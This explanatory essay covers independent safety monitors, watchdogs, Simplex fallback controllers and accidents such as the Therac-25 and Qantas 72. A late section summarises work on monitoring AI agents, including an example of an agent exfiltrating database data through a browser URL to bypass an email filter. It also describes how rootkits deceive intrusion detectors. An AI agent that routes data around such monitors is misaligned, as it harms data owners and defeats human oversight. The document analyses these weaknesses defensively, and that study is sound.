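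P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

The first term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel, and it can easily dominate the bound. With *p*_A = 0.001, *p*_B = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.00011, roughly 11 times the bound for a possibly perfect channel. Reducing ε to 0.000001 lowers the bound to about 0.000011, close to that for a possibly perfect channel. An ε small enough for one channel's lifetime may therefore be too large to support a strong claim about the whole system.

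### False activations

A second channel reduces missed demands, but it can also shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to these false activations. The simple channel increases their rate by at most the probability that it has a fault that can cause them, multiplied by the rate at which it would activate falsely if it had such a fault.

Suppose the system faces two demands a year and misses at most 0.002% of them, or an average of one every 25,000 years. Suppose also that the simple channel has a 1% chance of being prone to false activation, in which case it would shut the reactor down once a year. The expected rate is then one false shutdown every 100 years. False activations are much more frequent than missed demands in this example because they can happen at any time, not only when there is a demand. Whether that rate of false shutdowns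 is acceptable depends on what each one costs.

A wrong assumption in a monitor's design can be dangerous in an aircraft. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor reset part of the electronics and temporarily blanked their main displays. The monitor worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed that a measured roll rate above 40 degrees a second must mean faulty data, and the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

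Littlewood and Rushby also analyse systems in which the simple channel cannot do the complex one's job and only raises an alarm. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is then at most

*M* + *F*_A × *P*_B

Here *F*_A is the rate at which the main channel fails dangerously, *P*_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such failures, and *M* is the rate of undetected failures caused by anything the two share. If *P*_B is 0.001, the second term, *F*_A × *P*_B, is a thousandth of the main channel's own failure rate, but *M* stays the same however good the monitor is.

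### Shared sensor processing on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the accident to a faulty sensor unit and a limitation in the software that processed its data.

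The aircraft had three separate units that measured, among other things, the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. One of the three began to send brief false values, or spikes. The flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and had several defences against bad data:

- If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 was too far from the middle value of the three, the computers used the last good average for the next 1.2 seconds.
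- If any unit's value stayed too far from the middle value for more than 1 second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, they took one new average without comparing the three values again.

These defences worked against a single spike, a sudden permanent change and a steady drift. They failed if a first spike ended within a second and another was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. In a simulation of the first dive, a false reading of 50.6° and a correct one of 2.3° gave an average of about 26°. The wings would stall at that angle, so the computers pushed the nose down.

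Each flight computer had a command channel, which moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down), and a monitor channel, which calculated where the elevators should be. Both channels accepted the false value. According to the ATSB, they sampled the data at slightly different times, so their results differed briefly and the monitor channel registered a fault about two seconds after the dive began. Control of the elevators passed to a second computer. Less than three minutes later, more spikes led that computer to push the nose down again.

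The accident shows that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. A second flight-control program from another team would not have helped if both had used the same processed angle. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the sensor-processing software had no diverse backup, so the accident is not evidence that diverse programs fail together.

The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this software limitation had affected an aircraft's path, and it judged the risk within the limits that the certification rules set for an event this severe. Airbus redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit can no longer cause a dive.

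A shared rule about when to trust an alarm can be as dangerous as shared data. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The computer in control still counted as healthy, so the crew did not get the warning. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as essentially a common-cause failure, because the fuel system and its alarm relied on the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy.

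### Independence in safety standards

Safety standards require engineers to justify independence, but they do not always require separate hardware. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, if a plant's owner does not build the ordinary control system to the standard, that system must be independent of the plant's safety systems. The owner also cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours for it. If one system performs both safety and other functions, engineers must treat all of it as safety-related unless they can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. Two programs may run on the same computer if neither can corrupt the other's memory or use up its processor time.

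IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants such as refineries. Its 2016 edition restricts the sharing of devices whose failure would both create a dangerous situation and disable the protection against it, such as the tank's temperature probe if the controller and the cut-off both use it. It allows such sharing only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. This helps explain why, as Emerson reports, many plants still share sensors and valves.

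The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, distinguishes two requirements. Freedom from interference means that a failure in one component cannot spread to another and make it unsafe. Independence also requires that no common cause can make both components fail dangerously. Two programs that cannot access each other's memory might be free from interference but not independent, for example if both contain the same wrong formula.

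ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Carmakers can save work by meeting a grade D requirement with two components developed to grade B, but only if the components are independent. Two copies of the same software do not qualify. If one component does the work and the other monitors it, the monitor should get the higher grade. Aircraft guidelines are similar, according to Littlewood and Rushby. A main channel developed to the middle level, C, can form part of a system at the top level, A, if its monitor meets level A.

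## Giving the monitor power to act on its own

When a monitor detects a fault, something still has to act on the physical system in time. Suppose the hot-water tank's monitor has its own processor, probe and power supply, but can switch off the heater only by sending a message to the controller. If the controller's program has frozen, it never reads the message, and the water boils. The monitor worked correctly and shared no parts with the controller, but its response still depended on the controller, which had failed.

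The monitor can handle some faults by sending the controller a request. For example, if someone has entered a set point of 160°C, a working controller can still read the message and obey it. But a fault that leaves the heater on may also stop the controller from reading messages, so the monitor needs its own way to cut the power, such as a second relay in the heater circuit.

### Acting early enough

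Suppose the water must not exceed 100°C and a powerful heater warms it by 2°C per second. The monitor needs 1 second to detect a high temperature, and the heating takes another 3 seconds to stop. If the water crosses the monitor's threshold at 92°C, it is at 94°C when the monitor detects this and at 100°C when the heating stops. The cut-off must therefore act by 92°C. In general,

threshold ≤ limit − rate of rise × (detection time + response time)

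Each figure in the formula has to be the worst case. If the heater could sometimes manage 3°C per second, the threshold would have to be 88°C. If the response depends on the controller, the response time has no worst case, because a frozen program may never respond, and so no threshold is low enough. Lowering the threshold also means the cut-off will interrupt more harmless heating.

### Watchdogs and monitor-actuator pairs

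A watchdog is the simplest monitor that can act without the controller's help. It might count down from 500 milliseconds while the controller's program restarts the count every 100 milliseconds. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the watchdog forces the processor to restart by sending a signal along a wire. The designer must also make sure the heater stays off during the restart.

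A watchdog detects a missing signal but not a wrong command. It can also fail to detect that a program has stopped if the signal comes from the wrong place. Many processors have a hardware timer that regularly interrupts whatever is running and starts a short routine. If this routine restarts the watchdog's count, it may keep doing so after the part of the program that controls the heater has stopped. Some watchdogs make this failure less likely by requiring the program to answer questions correctly.

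A monitor-actuator pair can also catch wrong commands. The main processor, which engineers confusingly call the actuator, calculates the commands, and a second processor, the monitor, checks them. In a car with an electronic throttle, the main processor reads the accelerator pedal and calculates how far to open the throttle, which lets air into the engine. The monitor also reads the pedals and checks that the opening is reasonable. If the throttle is wide open while the driver is braking, the monitor can reset the main processor or close the throttle.

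Accepted practice for these pairs includes a rule about hardware and a rule about the response:

- The monitor runs on a separate microcontroller or other isolated hardware, so that a fault in the main processor cannot disturb it.
- The monitor can make the system safe whatever the main processor does or fails to do.

A wire that resets the main processor satisfies the rule about the response, but a message that relies on the main processor's software to perform the reset does not, even if the monitor is on its own chip. The main processor must also have no way to block the response, because faulty software might block it by accident.

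### Using a simple program to back up a complex one

Resetting or switching off a system interrupts its service. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, instead hands control to a fallback controller, a simpler one that engineers have verified. One of its inventors, Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that Bubble Sort, a slow and simple program, always sorts correctly. They also have a much faster program that is too complex to verify. They can use the fast program safely as follows:

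1. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in the list, but not change, add or delete any.
2. A timer limits how long the fast program may take.
3. If the program finishes in time, the verified component goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
4. If the program is late or the list is out of order, Bubble Sort does the job.

The final list is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program makes. Without the restriction in step 1, a program could return "1, 2, 3" every time and pass the check. The method is worthwhile because checking is much easier than sorting. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort may need 499,500.

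The unverified component can also be a person. Sha's example is a pump that gives a patient more morphine when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

### How Simplex switches controllers

Control commands are often harder to check than a sorted list. There may be no quick test of whether a given movement of an aircraft's elevators is the right one. Sha's solution is to allow a command of unknown quality as long as the fallback controller could still recover from the result. At each step, a Simplex system does the following:

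1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module, which is the monitor in this design, predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If the fallback controller could recover from that state, the decision module lets the command through.
4. If not, the decision module rejects the command and the fallback controller takes over.

Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback controller, if it took over, would keep the system within its limits from then on. Let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state that follows when the system in state *x* receives command *u*. The decision module accepts the complex controller's command *u* only if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*.

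A system that starts in *R* then never leaves it. An accepted command leads to a state in *R* because the decision module has checked that it does. A command from the fallback controller also leads to a state in *R*, because the fallback can carry on from there. This argument holds if the predictions are correct and the designers have worked out *R* correctly.

Some acceptable states lie outside *R*. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. *R* also depends on the fallback, so better brakes would let the complex controller drive faster or closer to the wall. For the tank, the fallback is to switch off the heater. With the heater at full power, *R* contains temperatures up to 94°C, because the heating takes 3 seconds to stop. The threshold is 2 degrees lower because detection takes one second.

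Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify in any such design:

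- **Protection.** Faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the fallback controller or the software that does the switching.
- **Timeliness.** The fallback controller always runs by its deadline.
- **Fault tolerance.** The fallback controller works correctly despite every fault that the designers have assumed can occur.

Protecting the fallback controller in memory is not enough, because it may never run if the complex controller uses all the processor's time. A fault-tolerance guarantee covers only the faults the designers listed, so it does not cover a power cut if they left that out. A simple fallback makes all this easier to verify, and its simplicity also makes a claim of perfection plausible in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for two channels.

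### When switching off is dangerous

A tank is safe when it is off, but many systems have no such state. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, point out that an automated car that stops after an error could cause an accident in a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway. Its fallback must be able to drive to a safer place, which requires sensors, a model of the surroundings and some ability to plan. These requirements make the fallback much harder to keep simple.

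Traffic also makes *R* hard to work out. In a basic Simplex design, engineers calculate the recoverable states in advance. But whether a car can still stop safely depends on what other drivers do, so Törngren and colleagues want the car to keep reassessing the risk as it drives. They also require the car to move to a safe condition if the fallback fails, since it would otherwise be driving without one.

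Simplex is one of a family of methods called runtime assurance, in which a safety mechanism can override an unverified controller while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues describe a mechanism that, instead of switching to another controller, changes each unsafe command as little as possible. If a controller requests 2 metres per second and the highest safe speed is 1.5, the mechanism orders 1.5. Both approaches guarantee safety only if the physical system stays close enough to the mathematical model of it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore see runtime assurance as supplementing some confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

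### Removing the parts that Simplex controllers share

A Simplex system can run both controllers on one computer, but then one fault in the operating system can stop both. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) criticise earlier methods for leaving systems exposed to faults in the operating system and the microprocessor in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*. Their System-Level Simplex moves the safety controller to separate hardware. They tested it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it. The design proved robust when they introduced faults into the software controller and the operating system. They also applied it to a pacemaker.

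Extra hardware adds size, weight and power consumption. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) kept everything on one chip and used a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The complex controller was a neural network running under Linux in one virtual machine. The fallback controller and the monitor ran in the other, which alone controlled the motors, so the neural network could only propose commands.

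Nesti and colleagues first tested this on an inverted pendulum. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced. The fallback controller should be able to steady the rod while the index is below 1. If the index reached 1, the monitor switched to the fallback, and it switched back to the neural network only when the index fell below 0.1. This gap kept the two controllers from alternating rapidly. In one run, the rod received a push and the neural network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the rod, and then switched back.

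This monitor was less strict than the Simplex rule because it checked the current state, not the state the next command would produce. A single bad command could in theory have taken the pendulum beyond recovery, though Nesti and colleagues never had a failure of this kind. They acknowledge that a design should include the prediction, but they left it out because their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious and time and computing resources were tight. Getting a command from the neural network took up to 3.976 milliseconds, and the system needed one every 4 milliseconds. The monitor also checked for missing commands, much as a watchdog would.

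The second test used a small rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. A laser scanner measured the distance to walls and obstacles ten times a second. As the rover got closer to something, the fallback controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

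In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the neural network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The speed limits took effect in the bends and when the rover weaved too close to a wall, and the rover reached the end without an emergency stop. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. It tested whether the system could handle bad commands, but not whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. The two virtual machines also share a chip, so a fault in its power supply could stop both.

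### Black-Box Simplex and unverified fallbacks

Verifying the fallback controller can be the hardest part of a Simplex design, particularly for aircraft and other systems with complicated motion. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to do so. In their design, the decision module always stores a plan, a list of commands that keeps the system safe indefinitely. A plan for a car might be to pull over and stay there. Each step goes like this:

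1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller adds further commands to make a complete plan that starts with this one.
3. The decision module simulates the plan to check that it is safe.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one, and the system carries out its first command.
5. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

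The system always has a safe plan, because the stored one remains safe until another safe plan replaces it. This holds even if both controllers are faulty. The design still requires a safe plan at the start, a correct decision module and an accurate model of the physical system. Engineers no longer have to trust the fallback controller, but they depend more on the model and the simulation.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove as well that the complex controller stays in charge if it never proposes an unrecoverable command, and if the fallback controller and decision module find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

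Black-Box Simplex was tested in simulations of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. Its fallback controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, let them come no closer than 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but they kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which forced larger detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let the four pass at 1,600 feet.

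The simulation could be too slow for real use. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between commands. A plan counts as safe only once the aircraft have been moving apart for several seconds, so many plans would take too long to check. The aircraft would stay safe by following the stored plan, but they might make little progress. Parallel or faster computers would help.

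### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). It treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, and equipment on a turntable converted that beam into X-rays and spread them out. The full beam was extremely dangerous if it reached a patient without that equipment in the way.

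An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented the machine from operating in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and did not duplicate all of this hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

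Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died after overdoses in 1986. In both cases, the operator had entered X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. If the operator finished the correction within about 8 seconds, the software moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at its X-ray setting. The machine shut itself off, but only after its software had registered three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Simulations suggest that the first patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The machine then displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was far too low. The operator pressed one key to continue, as she was used to doing, and the beam came on again.

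The Therac-20 had the same mistake in its software. Fuses and breakers on the University of Chicago's machine sometimes tripped three times a week when new students were using it. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the way the students edited their entries, and then to the fault behind the Tyler accidents. The Therac-20's protective circuits had prevented the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

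This is unusually direct evidence for independent interlocks, because the same software fault killed patients on one machine and only blew fuses on the other. The comparison covers only one fault, though. A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. Each pass added 1 to the counter, which returned to 0 after 255, so the software skipped every 256th check. An operator happened to press a button during a skipped check, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

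A separate turntable interlock would probably have prevented the Yakima accident, and AECL had already received requests for one. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, a consultant recommended an independent check of the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked AECL to install one. AECL instead changed the position switches and the software, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. It promised an independent position sensor and a hardware interlock only after the Yakima accident in 1987. It also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, without relying on the software. This circuit would have been more useful than a turntable interlock at Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for electrons but the beam was too strong.

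Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause. They also criticise AECL's software engineering, the machine's cryptic error messages and the company's failure to follow up reports of injuries. Better software might have prevented these overdoses, but Leveson and Turner expect complex software always to contain another bug. In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. Such backups may bring back the dependence on software that they were meant to remove.

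### Toyota's electronic throttle

The evidence about Toyota is less clear. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports of sudden acceleration, because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. The US government asked NASA to investigate whether the electronic throttle could also be responsible. In February 2011, NASA reported that it had found no electronic fault that could cause the large throttle openings behind dangerous acceleration, but that this did not prove such a fault was impossible.

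In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2005 Toyota Camry that had crashed in 2007, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined the source code with a team, testified for the plaintiffs that a single flipped bit in the main processor's memory could stop one of the tasks that its software runs side by side. This task calculated the throttle opening and also contained many of the fail-safes. If it stopped, the throttle could stay open, and the checks that should have closed it would no longer run.

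According to Barr, the watchdog would not have caught this, because a timer routine kept restarting the watchdog's count after the task had died. The car also had a separate monitor chip that could intervene, but by his account one of its main checks responded only to a change at the brake pedal. A driver who was already braking might have had to release the pedal completely before the acceleration would stop. Barr also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the processor's memory could correct flipped bits.

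The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Toyota denied that its electronics had caused the crash. Tests on cars confirmed that the throttle could stay open when experts deliberately stopped the task, but nobody showed that this had happened in the 2007 crash. The fault would have left no record, so Barr's explanation is hard to confirm or rule out. His testimony is therefore much stronger evidence that the design was weak than that it caused the crash. Putting the fail-safes in the task they were supposed to guard was a mistake whether or not it caused an accident.

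## What a separate monitor cannot see, and the harm it can do

Toyota's fail-safes ran inside the task they monitored. This made them likely to fail with it, but it also helped them detect its mistakes, because code inside a program can read everything the program calculates. A monitor on a separate chip can usually read only the program's inputs and outputs, so it can miss a mistake that has not yet affected the outputs.

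Suppose the hot-water tank's controller calculates the temperature from the probe's electrical resistance, and a programming mistake makes every result 15 degrees too high. When the water is at 70°C, the controller calculates 85°C. The heater is off, as it should be with a set point of 60°C, so a separate monitor that measures the water temperature and the heater's current detects nothing wrong. The mistake has no visible effect until the water cools below 60°C and the heater stays off. A line of code in the controller could have caught it at once by converting 85°C back into a resistance and comparing that with the probe's.

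### Self-checks in eight anti-missile programs

In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) measured how much this inside access helps. They asked 24 programmers to add self-checks to 8 of the anti-missile programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Each programmer first wrote checks using only the specification, then received one of the programs and added checks to its code. They ran the modified programs and compared the checks with voting, in which any disagreement between versions reveals an error.

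Only 34 of the checks detected a real fault. The programmers wrote just 4 of those from the specification alone and the other 30 while looking at the code. A specification defines the required results but rarely mentions the intermediate values. Only someone who has read the code knows, for example, that a certain variable holds a cosine and must lie between −1 and 1.

The self-checks also found 6 faults that had been missed when 28 versions were compared over a million inputs. Leveson and colleagues attribute this to the checks' access to the program's internal state. Voting compares only final results, and a wrong intermediate value often leads to the right final result, as in the tank. Voting cannot easily be extended to intermediate values, because programs written by different people calculate different ones, and forcing them to match would defeat the purpose of writing several versions.

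The self-checks were not better overall, however. On 100,000 new inputs, self-checks and voting identified the same number of faults, though not the same ones. When a self-check detected a fault, it caught every failure the fault caused, while groups of two or three versions caught only some of them.

The checks also did harm. Many reported errors that did not exist, and some introduced new faults into programs that had worked. Others might have been effective but were in the wrong place in the code. The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write useful checks. One in effect rewrote the calculation independently and had the program compare the two results. This check caught only 13 of 80 failures. It worked like a vote between two versions and had the same weakness.

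This was one experiment with one short specification, and the faults were programming mistakes, so the self-diagnosis argument still applies to a broken processor or an attacker. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants a conceptually separate monitor, because the checks that ignored how the program worked found the fewest faults. How much this matters depends largely on what the monitor is for. A cut-off that trips at 90°C would never have found the mistake in the temperature calculation, but it could still prevent a scalding.

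### Reading a computer's memory from outside

Designers of intrusion detectors face the same choice. A detector that runs on the monitored computer can inspect that computer's files and programs closely, but a rootkit can feed it false data. A detector on the network is harder to attack, but it has to infer from traffic what is happening inside the computer.

In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, proposed a way to keep both advantages. The monitored computer becomes a virtual machine, and the detector runs outside it on the same hardware. The hypervisor that separates the two provides three things:

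- **Isolation.** Software in the virtual machine cannot alter the detector, even if an intruder controls the whole operating system.
- **Inspection.** The detector can read all of the virtual machine's memory, processor registers and device settings.
- **Interposition.** The hypervisor can stop the virtual machine when it tries to do something specific, such as write to a protected part of memory.

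A detector inside the machine could get a list of the running programs from the operating system, but a detector outside has to work it out from memory, which it reads only as a long row of numbered bytes. Suppose the operating system keeps a record for each program, with the program's name 500 bytes from the start and the address of the next record 80 bytes from the start. The detector needs the location of the first record, both of these distances, and the way the operating system's own addresses correspond to positions in physical memory. If an update inserts an 8-byte field before the name, the detector reads the wrong bytes.

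Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, contains a library that does this translation. They built the library from a tool for analysing crashed Linux kernels, and it takes the layout of the records from debugging information in the kernel's program file. Each operating system needs its own library. Even with this library, Livewire cannot always check all of a running program's code for alterations. It hashes only the parts in memory, because other parts may be on disk at the time.

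Livewire's "lie detector" test uses the virtual machine's own reports without trusting them. It logs in to the virtual machine, requests a list of running programs in the ordinary way and compares it with the list reconstructed from memory. If the lists differ, something inside is probably hiding a program. This test was especially effective against rootkits. Another test protected sensitive parts of the kernel from changes and blocked the installation of all three kernel backdoors in the published results. One of these was SucKIT, which could run for up to 30 seconds before Copilot detected it. Tests that wait for a forbidden event caused no measurable slowdown on a task that triggered none of them.

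An intruder can still attack the translation. The kernel finds its services through a table of addresses, which rootkits often alter. A more careful intruder leaves the table alone, makes an altered copy elsewhere and redirects the kernel to the copy. A detector that keeps checking the original finds nothing wrong. Livewire blocks the most obvious ways of doing this, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum concede that it left many other structures unprotected. An intruder could also join the end of a list in memory to its beginning, so that the library follows it forever. Isolation protects the detector's code, but the detector still interprets memory using assumptions that an intruder can break. The hypervisor also becomes part of the trusted computing base, although some hypervisors of the time had only about 30,000 lines of code.

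### Gray failure

A monitor can miss serious trouble even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents at Microsoft's cloud service Azure in which customers had severe problems while the failure detectors reported a healthy system. The paper defines a gray failure as one where at least one user of a system, either a person or another program, observes that it is unhealthy but the system's own observer does not.

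In one type of incident, a driver bug cut a virtual machine's network connection. The failure detector ran on a remote computer and relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is still running. The virtual machine passed each heartbeat to a program on its own physical host, which forwarded it over a connection that still worked, so the heartbeats kept arriving and nothing happened until a customer complained.

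Gray failures can also turn redundancy into a weakness. Suppose a data centre has 20 central switches, and answering one request means sending messages to 100 servers, each through a switch chosen at random. If a switch stops completely, the network sends messages around it. If it only loses some of them, the network keeps using it. The chance that a request passes through that switch at least once is

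1 − (19/20)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

One bad switch can therefore delay almost every request. Adding more switches makes it likelier that at least one of them is bad.

Huang and colleagues suggest measuring several signs of health instead of a single heartbeat, and sending test messages between servers to imitate what users experience, though too many test messages can burden a system that is already struggling. Because each component has only a partial view, they also propose combining observations from many components in a separate layer outside the core system. Their remedy is thus partly a better outside monitor. The heartbeat detector failed because its signal took a different path from the customers' traffic, and a detector inside the same host could have failed in the same way. In a 2024 talk, Li and Huang still blamed gray failures for the major breakdowns in cloud services.

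### Watchdogs generated inside the program

Some failures affect background work, such as saving data to disk, so no outside user can see them for a while. Lou, Huang and Smith studied 100 cases in which part of a server program failed while the rest kept running (*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, 2020). The cases came from five widely used systems, including the Apache web server and ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. In 48 cases, a function was stuck but the program could still send heartbeats. Specific conditions, such as bad input or a fault in another program, triggered 71 of the failures, so testing before release would probably have missed many of them. Developers took a median of six days and five hours to diagnose a failure.

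Lou and colleagues therefore put the watchdog inside the program. Unlike a simple timer, it regularly tries out the kinds of operation that the program performs. Their tool, OmegaGen, creates such watchdogs automatically:

1. It searches the source code for loops that keep running as long as the server does.
2. Within them, it selects operations that the environment can disrupt, such as writing to a disk or waiting for another task. It leaves out arithmetic and sorting, which developers can test in advance.
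3. It copies these operations into small checking routines.
4. It adds code to the main program that supplies the routines with current data, since many failures occur only with particular data.
5. While the server runs, the watchdog executes the routines alongside it. An error message, or an operation that takes longer than 4 seconds, counts as a sign of failure.

In one ZooKeeper outage, a task got stuck while writing a record. A watchdog for that task would try a similar write, get stuck in the same way and report which operation had failed. To avoid damaging real data, the watchdog works on copies and writes to a test file in the same directory.

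The watchdog is designed to share the program's memory and surroundings so that the same faults affect both. If the whole program pauses to clear unused memory, for example, all the checks run late, and the delay is a sign of trouble. This reverses the usual advice to avoid common causes of failure, and it works because problems in the watchdog are used as evidence about the program.

Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real failures. The generated watchdogs detected 20 of them, in a median of 4.2 seconds, and narrowed down the location of 18. The best hand-written detector caught 11 and located 8. In another test, on ZooKeeper, the watchdogs caught 13 of 16 artificial failures, and they reduced the throughput of the tested systems by 5.0 to 6.6%, according to a 2020 blog summary of the paper.

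The watchdogs are generally ineffective when a program silently produces wrong results, which happened in 15 of the 100 cases. Detecting those failures requires a statement of what the right results are. Lou's dissertation later addressed them with a tool called Oathkeeper, which draws on past failures. An inside watchdog also cannot report anything if the whole program crashes. A plain heartbeat detects that easily, so the two kinds of monitor complement each other.

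### The argument for built-in enforcement

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) takes the case against separate monitors further. It concerns AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions such as sending emails or querying databases. The two boundaries are the limits of what an agent can do and of what its rules cover. Different teams usually draw these boundaries at different times, so they do not match, and some of the agent's actions fall under no rule.

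McCann's example is an agent with an email tool, a database tool and a web browser. A filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent retrieves sensitive data from the database, writes it into a web address and opens that address in the browser. The data leaves the company without passing through the filter.

McCann argues that a separate monitor does not solve this, because it observes only what the agent's system exposes to it and can become outdated when the system changes. Even a small gap in coverage also becomes more likely to let an action through as the agent takes more actions. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 actions and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

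McCann would instead remove the agent's ability to act directly. The agent's code could only produce a structured request, such as "send this email to this address". A single component would check each request against the agent's permissions and then either carry it out or refuse. The agent would have no other way to act, so the rules would cover every action. The check would also record what happened, so the record could not diverge from the system's actions as a separate log can. In a test on a working system, requests took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without, so any delay the checks added was too small to measure.

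The argument is convincing against a monitor that only watches. But McCann concedes that a monitor that can block actions becomes the governing boundary. The proposal is then close to Anderson's reference monitor, which is a form of separation. McCann's argument supports having a checkpoint that nothing can bypass, whether or not it runs on separate hardware.

The 63% figure from the calculation about gaps is a poor estimate of the risk of harm, because an action that escapes the monitor is not necessarily harmful. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and 1% of actions escape at random, the chance of a harmful action escaping in 1,000 attempts is only about 0.1%. The figure also doesn't fit an attacker, who does not act at random and needs only one unmonitored route.

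A checkpoint with complete coverage can still make the wrong decision. In McCann's example, the agent has permission to use the browser, so a request to open a web address is allowed even if the address contains stolen data. To stop it, the checkpoint would have to judge whether the address contains anything sensitive, which McCann says filters cannot do reliably. McCann accepts that such a system will enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one. A separate monitor that looks for unusual traffic might reveal a mistake in the policy, and it would not share a programming error in the checkpoint. Adding the checkpoint also requires rebuilding most existing agent software, so for many systems a separate monitor is the only option available soon.

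### False alarms and false interventions

If a monitor misses too many faults, its designers may make it more sensitive, which produces more false alarms. When real faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose the tank's monitor checks the temperature once a second, and one check in a million wrongly signals overheating. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the monitor raises about 32 false alarms a year. If the controller fails once in ten years, only about 1 alarm in 300 is real.

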